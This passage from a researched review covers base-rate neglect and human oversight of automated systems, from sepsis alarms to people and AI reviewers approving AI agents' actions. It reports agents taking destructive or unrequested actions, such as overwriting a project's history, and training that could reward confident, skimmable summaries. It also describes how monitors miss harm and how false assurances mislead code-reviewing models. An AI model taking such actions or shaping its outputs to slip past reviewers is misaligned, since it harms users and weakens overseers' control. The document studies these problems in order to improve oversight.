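The new version was more accurate than the old one at every site, and the results largely matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Most alarms were still false. The program was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of alarms was right in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. With MetroHealth's false positive rate and Oregon's base rate, about half of the alarms would have been right. The results exclude the 10–30% of sepsis cases in which patients became septic within an hour of arrival and before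 a blood count was available, because the program cannot score them reliably.

These figures count at most one alarm per hospital visit. When the researchers instead counted every score above the threshold, only 2–4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. Both measures are correct, but a nurse who receives repeated alarms may care more about the second.

In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Epic's separate program for children has a more extreme form of the same problem. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, 189 of which involved sepsis. The program found 36% of these cases, and 3% of its alarms were right. Among children without an alarm, 99% had no sepsis, which the article counts in the program's favour. A program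 that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.9% by that measure, because only about one visit in 880 involved sepsis.

### Developers' own errors

A system can be less accurate than advertised because patients and hospitals differ, so the gap doesn't prove that its developers reasoned badly. Better evidence of bad reasoning comes from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), which examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper contained at least three. More than half used unsuitable performance measures at least in part, and 10% fully committed the base-rate fallacy, which here meant overestimating how well a detector worked by ignoring how rare attacks are.

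Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, but only 49 of the 135 they contacted replied. Of these, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy was frequent in security papers, but only 46% thought it easy to avoid. This suggests that knowing about the fallacy does not make it easy to prevent, though people interested in the problem may have been more likely to reply.

One of their experiments shows how a program can pass a test for the wrong reason. A detector caught 96% of malicious phone apps when those apps came from Chinese stores and the harmless ones came from Google's store, but only 85% when both kinds came from Google's store. One of the features it had relied on most was a link to Google's store, which indicated where an app came from more than whether it was harmful. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in every eleven apps were harmless. A developer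 who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the failure.

Label errors can also create false confidence. Labellers may miss some rare cases because of the low-prevalence effect. Suppose they miss 30 of the 100 frauds in a test set of 10,000 claims, the same share that volunteers missed in Wolfe's experiment when 1% of displays contained a target. A program that flagged exactly the 100 real frauds would appear to raise 30 false alarms, while one that repeated the labellers' mistakes would look perfect. The agency would also estimate the fraud rate at 0.7% instead of 1%. Real labellers may do better or worse than those volunteers, but the sepsis labels similarly omitted cases that clinicians never recognised.

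Developers also tend to report tests that favour their own work. Intharah and colleagues found that, in papers by the inventors of new SMOTE variants, the variants beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Independent studies found smaller gains when they used strong models and well-chosen thresholds. Some inventors may have kept testing until they found data on which their method won. But journals also prefer successes, so we can't tell from the 79% how much of the problem comes from the inventors' judgment.

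Buyers should expect a program to be less accurate than its developers report. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside tests of Epic's programs. On average, the programs were less accurate than Epic had reported. Epic responded that most of the tests concerned its first-generation models. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues found a similar problem across intensive care programs, which lost 0.037 in accuracy on average when researchers tested them on outside data, and more than 0.05 in about half of the studies.

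There is much less evidence about how developers think than about how physicians or judges do. The studies above examine papers and products, which reflect deadlines and commercial interests as well as developers' judgment. The team whose detector of malicious commands raised more false alarms than they expected attributed their wrong expectation to the base-rate fallacy, but that is one team's account of its own mistake. No one seems to have run an experiment in which working developers see realistic test results and predict how often the alarms will be right.

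### Better tests before a system goes into use

The most direct remedy is to test a program on cases in their natural proportions. This can require many cases, since 10,000 patients include only about ten with a disease that affects 1 in 1,000. A developer can instead collect extra cases of the disease, measure the sensitivity and false positive rate separately, and use Bayes' rule to calculate what fraction of alarms will be right at the real base rate.

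That calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the false positive rate. Suppose a program catches 90% of cases and raises no false alarms among 500 healthy people. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people, as few as 13% of the alarms might be correct. For rare events, developers therefore need to test far more healthy cases than sick ones.

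If developers stated in advance how much worse a missed case is than a needless alarm, they could not choose whichever threshold looks best on the test data. If a missed case does nine times as much harm, the program should raise an alarm when the chance of disease is above 10%. For a program trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, used where 1% are sick, and not corrected for the difference, the equivalent threshold is 92%. Agreeing on the relative harms would also have made the dispute over Epic's threshold easier to settle, because the two sides could have asked whether the alarms were worth the staff's time. Fixing the score itself in advance makes less sense, since the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems.

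Outside evaluations have the best record of exposing inflated claims, but they often come late. The Michigan evaluation appeared three years after Epic released the first version, and the four-system test appeared more than three years after the second. Alarms can also distort an evaluation once staff respond to them. The 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those orders can help create a case that seems to confirm it. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

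A hospital that does not already rely on sepsis alarms could avoid this by running the program silently before staff see any alarms. The four health systems could not do so because they already relied on such alarms for patient care. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, a hospital would need about 9,300 visits to collect 100 correct alarms and some 400 false ones, and MetroHealth has that many visits in about five weeks. Those alarms would be enough to estimate the share of correct alarms to within about four percentage points.

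## People who approve the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps it chooses itself, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might take, so developers can't test it in advance as thoroughly as a hospital can test a sepsis alarm by running it silently before anyone relies on it. Developers have therefore asked users to approve risky steps as they come up, or to review the finished work. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programming, where agents are most common.

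### What users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before it changed any file or ran any command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. But when the agent presented a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time.

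Users approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't show whether the interruptions stop harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

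In 2026, developers began having another AI model approve individual steps. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August, has a model check risky actions and block those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving requests manually. OpenAI's agent Codex and the code editor Cursor offer similar reviewers. Users of these modes still approve plans and review finished code, but they are only occasionally asked to approve a single command.

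### Rare harm and habitual approval

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, and the example it gives, sending an email to a customer, is usually harmless. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 would do serious harm. Then 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A perfect reviewer would also approve 99.9%, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Users who reject 3% turn down 3,000 requests, and at most 100 of those can be harmful, so at least 29 in 30 rejections must have some other reason, such as an approach the user dislikes.

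Careful reading also brings little visible reward. If a user spends five seconds on each request and catches 14% of the harmful ones, she reads for about ten hours for each one she catches. Saving a company's customer database is well worth ten hours, but she notices the time much more than the harm she prevents, and she learns from nearly every request that approval was fine. Searchers show the low-prevalence effect under these conditions.

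An AI reviewer has the opposite problem, because most of its flags are false. Anthropic found that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. On the same 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be right. Its fast first stage alone would flag 93 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones, so a slower second stage re-examines those flags. If only 10 of the requests were harmful, 2% of the blocks would be right.

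Figures from OpenAI suggest that false blocks are common in practice too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 720 needed permission to go beyond the area where the agent may work freely. The AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If it denies 0.9% of harmless requests, it would deny six or seven of 720 even if none were harmful.

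### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested users' attention with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

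Programmers might be more careful with their own code than the testers were, since nothing the testers approved could hurt them. Anthropic sells the AI reviewer, and the article doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer rejected harmless commands in this experiment. The decline over a session may partly reflect that people who click quickly get through more requests, and so make up more of the later data. Still, these weaknesses alone can't easily explain a failure rate of 86% on clearly dangerous commands.

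These testers would also have added little to the AI reviewer. It missed 116 of the commands, and testers rejected 6 of those, or 5%. Using both checks would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the AI reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too, so the two checks' errors were not independent.

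### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Reviewing a plan or finished work takes more judgment than approving a command. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge an AI model's answers in fields they don't know. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the larger of their two experiments, measured by hours of work, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. After revising their probabilities, they researched the question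 online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by always accepting the model's answer. Participants' own research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Someone who weighs informative evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer.

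Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. In one question, people had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Both translations began with the same words, and only the word for "cry" could settle which was better. The model correctly explained that the shared words mean "At the funeral, I". Anyone who looked this up would find that the model was right, but that finding has a likelihood ratio of 1 because the explanation is true whichever translation is better.

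Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Participants may have trusted the model too little at first and corrected this later, or the websites they found may have misled them. Their research also helped somewhat, since their confidence rose more when the model was right than when it was wrong. Another ten people did the task without AI help and also got 73% right, but their individual scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants who saw the model's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of those participants. The group is tiny, but its results suggest that the model's answers held back the best researchers as well as helping the worst.

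The other experiment used a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and let 192 people question it in conversation. They got 71% right, compared with 75% for the model's original answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

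Both models are old. Deferring to a better model would be right more often, and reviewing it usefully would be harder. Under the earlier rule for overruling, if a model errs 25% of the time, a reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If the model errs 2% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely.

### Corrections that take effort

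The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that reviewers avoid corrections that take effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which online workers checked greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

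The researchers randomly varied three things: whether a worker who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would get a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. The bonus and the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference. Workers who had to correct the figures they rejected made fewer rejections and let more errors through.

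Yet their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics. The extra effort made people less willing to object, but this did not reduce overall accuracy in this experiment. That reluctance would be harmful where a missed error does much more damage than a needless objection, as is often the case when an agent can delete files.

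Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, but fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey on attitudes. The result also depends on how common errors were, and sceptics had an advantage because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. At that error rate, for example, a sceptic who rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones would judge 73% of suggestions correctly, while a more trusting colleague who rejects 60% and 20% would judge 69% correctly. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the sceptic would score 70% and the colleague 80%. An organisation that chose sceptics as reviewers because of this experiment might therefore get more mistakes overall, though the choice could still make sense if it cared mainly about missed errors.

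Reviewers' knowledge mattered more than any of the three conditions. Reviewers caught 82% of suggestions with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were on the screen.

### Whether approving weakens the approver

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way developers build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue her own goal while checking plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. As the agent does more of the work, she practises less and loses track of the details, so she is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

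Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired user who approves whatever reads smoothly rewards the agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later versions then produce more of these summaries, which makes careful review even less likely. Studies support parts of this loop by showing, for example, that people prefer and trust models that agree with them. Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential" and cite no demonstration of it in a working agent.

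The claim that oversight wears down the overseer covers two effects that need different remedies. One is a loss of attention. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test may be an example, and searchers in the laboratory partly recovered their attention after a burst of frequent targets. The other is a loss of skill, which would remain after a rest. The evidence that working with agents causes it comes mostly from programmers' own reports and studies of related tasks. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can spot an agent's mistake. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so any loss of skill should be measurable within a few years.

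The paper proposes six groups of measures, and the evidence for them varies:

| Measure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's | Experiments with other AI advice found less over-reliance, but users may dislike it |
| Fewer and larger decisions | The agent presents a finished batch of changes for one review | Users reject far more plans than single requests, perhaps because more plans need changing |
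| Monitoring of reviewers | A manager plants known errors and counts how many the user catches | Anthropic's test exposed poor review this way; in visual search, planting one target didn't help people find others |
| Training | The user regularly does the task without AI | Indirect, such as the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without software after it arrived |
| Breaks and rotation | Nobody approves requests for hours on end | Testers did worse late in a session, but the test didn't include breaks |
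| Roles and incentives | The approver doesn't benefit from approving | Bonuses for accuracy had no clear effect in Beck's experiment or Recchia's first one |

Planting errors is the most clearly useful method, for the same reason that staging attacks is useful for security analysts. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

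They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while she keeps track of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users shift from approving steps to interrupting the agent, which might be an adaptation, and a good one if they interrupt at the right moments.

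### AI models as first reviewers

There is a strong case for letting an AI model review routine requests first. In Anthropic's test, the model's detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. AI review also spares users most interruptions. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that only about 7% of conversations are interrupted at all.

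Evidence about harm in real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. The reviewer's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating their reviewer as a guarantee of security.

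AI reviewers, like any alarm, face a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. OpenAI has a model review every change to the company's code, and set it to catch somewhat fewer faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people bypass a system that raises too many.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. The user might still be able to help in such cases, because she knows better than the reviewer what she meant.

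Asking the user to recheck everything the reviewer approves would waste that knowledge. In the earlier example, the reviewer approves about 99,500 requests, of which 17, or 1 in 5,900, are harmful. If users caught 5% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, they would have to read all 99,500 requests to stop about one of them. But about one in six of the actions the reviewer blocks is harmful, and the user can often tell at once whether she wanted a blocked action.

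### False assurances and false alarms

AI reviewers can also rely too much on other programs. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this in language models that look for security flaws in code. Programmers often give such models notes from a scanning tool, which lists risky operations and the checks that protect them. Liu and Gao took pairs of code samples, one with a flaw and one with that flaw fixed, and varied only the notes. Some notes were accurate, some listed a check that the code lacked, and some reported an existing check as missing.

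For one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, the results were:

| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code that the model recognised as flawed (false notes were assurances) | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed code that the model recognised as safe (false notes were alarms) | 67% | 79% |

False alarms made this model more accurate because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. It seldom investigated false assurances, although each one cited a specific line that it could have examined. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models from four companies. On average, false assurances moved the models' verdicts towards the false claim by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did.

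Mammogram readers similarly dismissed many false marks but missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. Allegheny's screeners, who also had the call and the family's records, compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. A model that reads only code and notes has to find any reason for concern in the code itself. Anthropic avoids part of the problem by having its reviewer judge the agent's actions without seeing the agent's explanations of them.

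Liu and Gao had models judge single functions in isolation. Half of the functions were flawed, and none of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the size of the effect may differ in the reviewers that most programmers use. Telling the models to treat assurances with suspicion seemed to help at first but failed when the researchers repeated the test on new code. Having a model check each note separately, and then showing it which notes had proved false, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing it under true notes. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

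## Feedback, training and explanations as remedies

Liu and Gao's language model became more accurate when it learned which notes had proved false. People might also improve if they learned how their own cases turned out. A caseworker who keeps hearing that flagged claims were honest could learn how often flags are right without doing any arithmetic. Experiments show that such feedback helps less than expected, especially when people already think they know the answer.

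### Two hundred rounds of the same problem

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, a problem about 100 projects, of which 15 were successes and 85 were failures. A computer picked a project at random and ran a test on it that was right 80% of the time, for successes and failures alike. The students had to state the chance that the project was a success if the test was positive, and the chance if it was negative. For a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

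(0.15 × 0.80) ÷ (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 ÷ 0.29 = 41%

For a negative result, the right answer is 4%.

In the first round, 56% of the 64 students answered 80% and 20%, which are the answers someone would give if they ignored the base rate completely. Only about 5% gave the right answers. The students then repeated the task for another 199 rounds, each with a new random project, and after each one they saw whether the project had succeeded. A list of all past results stayed on the screen, and one of their answers determined their chance of winning $25. By the last round, the average student had seen 59 positive results, and only about 24 of those projects had succeeded.

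The average answer for a positive result fell from 64% to 53% after 100 rounds, then hardly changed, and was 54% after 200. That was still above 50%, even though most projects with a positive result were failures. By the end, 36% of students were within ten points of the frequencies they had seen, but 34% were still within ten points of 80% and 20%.

Another 64 students saw the same kind of results but were never told the 15% and 80% figures. From experience alone, they reached an average of 46%. The students who were told the figures did worse. Esponda and colleagues traced the difference to those in the informed group who had ignored the base rate in the first round, because the rest of that group ended up about as accurate as the students who never learned the figures.

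### Confidence and attention

The students who ignored the base rate could learn. In another version, the researchers told students after the first round that their answers were wrong, but didn't give them the right ones. The average then fell to 43%, and those who had started by ignoring the base rate did about as well as everyone else.

| What students received | Average final answer for a positive result |
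|---|---|
| The figures, and results one at a time | 54% |
| Results one at a time, without the figures | 46% |
| The figures, results one at a time, and a message that their first answers were wrong | 43% |
| The figures, and a running summary of the results | 44% |
| A running summary, without the figures | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

Confidence also affected how much feedback people wanted. In another version, students could lock in their answers at any point and have the computer repeat them for the remaining rounds, though this did not let them leave earlier. Only half of the students who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of results, compared with 94% of those who did not.

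The running summary removed most of the effort of learning by showing how many positive results there had been so far and what share of those projects had succeeded. Even so, 8% of the students who had both the figures and the summary ignored the base rate completely in the first round and again in the last.

To separate the effects of confidence and attention, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple learning model. It can be written as

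final answer = (*c* × first answer + *a* × *n* × observed frequency) ÷ (*c* + *a* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of relevant results a person has seen, *a* is the share of them she takes in, and *c* is her confidence, measured as the number of results that would carry as much weight with her as her first answer. For positive results, students who knew the figures had an estimated *c* of 4.2 and *a* of 0.10, while those who did not had an estimated *c* of 2.2 and *a* of 0.18.

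For example, a student might start at 64% and see 59 positive results, 41% of them successes. With a *c* of 4.2 and an *a* of 0.10, she ends at 51%, a little below the actual average. If she kept her confidence but was as attentive as the students without the figures, she would end at 48%. If she kept her low attention but had their level of confidence, she would end at 47%. Her confidence and her low attention therefore matter about equally. If she took in every result, she would reach 43% despite her confidence, which is why a summary works so well.

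This suggests that the benefits agency may need to do more than tell a caseworker how each claim turned out. If she believes that a flag means a 90% chance of fraud, she can treat every honest claimant as an exception. A running count of the flags she has seen and how many were right would be harder to explain away. The agency could also hide the program's accuracy figures so that she had to learn from results, but the summary brought nearly the same benefit without withholding information.

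### What people carry over to a new problem

Someone can correct an answer without understanding why it was wrong. The researchers showed both groups of students summarised results until almost everyone was close to the right answers. To see whether the students had learned to use base rates, they then gave everyone a new problem, this time with the figures and no feedback. The base rate was 95% and the test was right 85% of the time, so the correct answers were 99% for a positive result and 77% for a negative one.

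Of the students who had known the figures in the original problem, 25% gave answers close to complete neglect of the base rate, compared with 47% of those who had learned only from results. Seeing their own reasoning fail had apparently taught some students that the base rate matters, while the others had mainly learned the right numbers for one problem. But even the group that did better had learned the lesson incompletely, with average answers of 85% and 41%.

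A training course could use this by having people commit to an answer based on the figures before they see the results. Trainers should not assume that people can then handle any base rate. A trained caseworker who moved to a different kind of benefit, where fraud was more or less common, would probably need a new summary of results.

Confidence also hindered learning in a problem that didn't involve base rates. Participants and a computer voted between a payment of $6 and an option that paid either $10 or nothing. The second option took effect only if both voted for it, and the computer did so only when it would pay $10. Voting for it therefore carried no risk, but it looked like a gamble, and only about a third of participants chose it at first. After 99 rounds with feedback, 57% did, compared with 75% of participants who had not known the payments or the computer's rule. Clear instructions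 can do harm if they make a wrong answer look obvious. When the researchers described the same options in a more complicated way, participants were less sure of their first choice, and 70% ended up choosing correctly.

### When people's decisions determine the feedback

The students saw the outcome of every project, whatever they had answered. At work, people often see only the outcomes that their own decisions produce. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians in that position would notice that an AI system's classification was worthless.

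In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients. The system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the treatment and the other half less sensitive. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients, so the correct rating of the treatment's effectiveness was 50 out of 100 for each group. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment, so the correct rating was 0.

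| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated, first experiment | 89% | 56% |
| Average rating, first experiment (correct: 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Share treated, second experiment | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating, second experiment (correct: 0) | 68 | 47 |

The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments, the recovery rate among treated patients. The physicians may have judged the treatment by how many treated patients got better, and given little weight to how many would have got better anyway. That would be closely related to base-rate neglect. The label also made the comparison harder, because a physician who treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients left only about three untreated, far too few to show how such patients fare without treatment.

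These physicians had no other information about the disease or the system. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some may have assumed somebody had validated the classification, in which case relying on it was reasonable. But the physicians rated the treatment after seeing 60 outcomes, and their ratings still followed the label.

Feedback of this kind can't correct a program's errors unless some decisions go against its predictions. If a benefits agency investigates only flagged claims, its caseworkers won't learn how much fraud there is among the others. To find out, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims and include the results in its summary.

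### Whether high stakes help

People might reason better if the stakes were higher. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others about $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income. A preliminary round without bonuses gave a third point of comparison.

One set of questions was about base rates, for instance the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Students answered one question in percentages and another in counts of people, with a diagram. The researchers accepted any answer within five points of the correct one.

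| | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Correct answers, counts and diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Average time, percentages | 5 minutes | 7½ minutes |
| Average time, counts and diagram | 6 minutes | 9½ minutes |

The large bonus made students work about 50% longer on these questions, but accuracy did not change significantly for questions in either percentages or counts. The data rule out an improvement of more than about four points for percentages, but a gain of up to 18 points remains possible for counts. The 68 economists and economics students whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected accuracy to rise by about a quarter.

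The large bonus clearly helped with only one type of task, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong but easy to check. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but then the bat alone would cost 110. The correct answer is 5. People can catch that mistake by checking their answer, but more effort may not help someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result. Enke and colleagues likewise conclude that people lacked the right way of looking at the problem rather than motivation.

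This fits the finding that accuracy bonuses didn't help the chest X-ray readers or the online workers who checked emissions figures. But motivated searchers were less prone to the low-prevalence effect, perhaps because searching longer does turn up more targets.

### Risks stated as counts

Counts make the calculation easier than percentages do. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, illustrate this with a physician who has no books and has seen 1,000 people. Ten of them had a disease, and 8 of those had a certain symptom. Of the 990 without the disease, 95 had the symptom. To estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, she divides 8 by the 103 people who had the symptom and gets 7.8%. She can ignore the base rate because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it. Someone given the same information in percentages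 must multiply each rate by the right share of the population before dividing.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. They counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the student's written working followed Bayes' rule or a valid shortcut. The students got 46% of answers right when the problems used counts and 16% when they used percentages. In a later test with physicians, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) also found that 46% of answers were correct with counts.

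Other studies found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* The final version of their meta-analysis, published in 2017, found average success rates of 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities, so about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong even with counts. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

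The counts must also come from cases in their natural proportions, since a balanced test set makes positive results look far more reliable than they are. An agency that has the right counts can do the division for its staff. Showing staff the counts is more useful when they have to adapt the answer to a case, for example after a second check on a flagged claim, or explain it to someone else.

### Pooled results for people who see AI advice

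Most of these experiments tested whether people can work out a probability, but organisations need to know whether people make better decisions with a program's advice. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

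| Performance of a person with AI | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice therefore helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better to use only people or only the AI, whichever was more accurate. In one experiment, people got 55% right when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% and the two together got 69%. When classifying pictures of birds in the same experiment, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

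Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference overall. Humans and AI together did somewhat better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options, but only about a tenth of the results were for creative tasks. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

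The results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks that researchers choose may not resemble real work. The AI systems tested are also old. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and adding a person's judgment lowered accuracy on tasks where the AI was better.

### Explanations with and without feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. An earlier survey they cite found feedback in only 6 of 124 studies.

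They then compared the results with and without feedback, again using the better of person and AI as the standard:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

In studies where the AI explained its answers, results were 0.60 higher with feedback (interval 0 to 0.94), but feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This pattern would not show in an average across all studies, which may be why the original meta-analysis found no effect of explanations.

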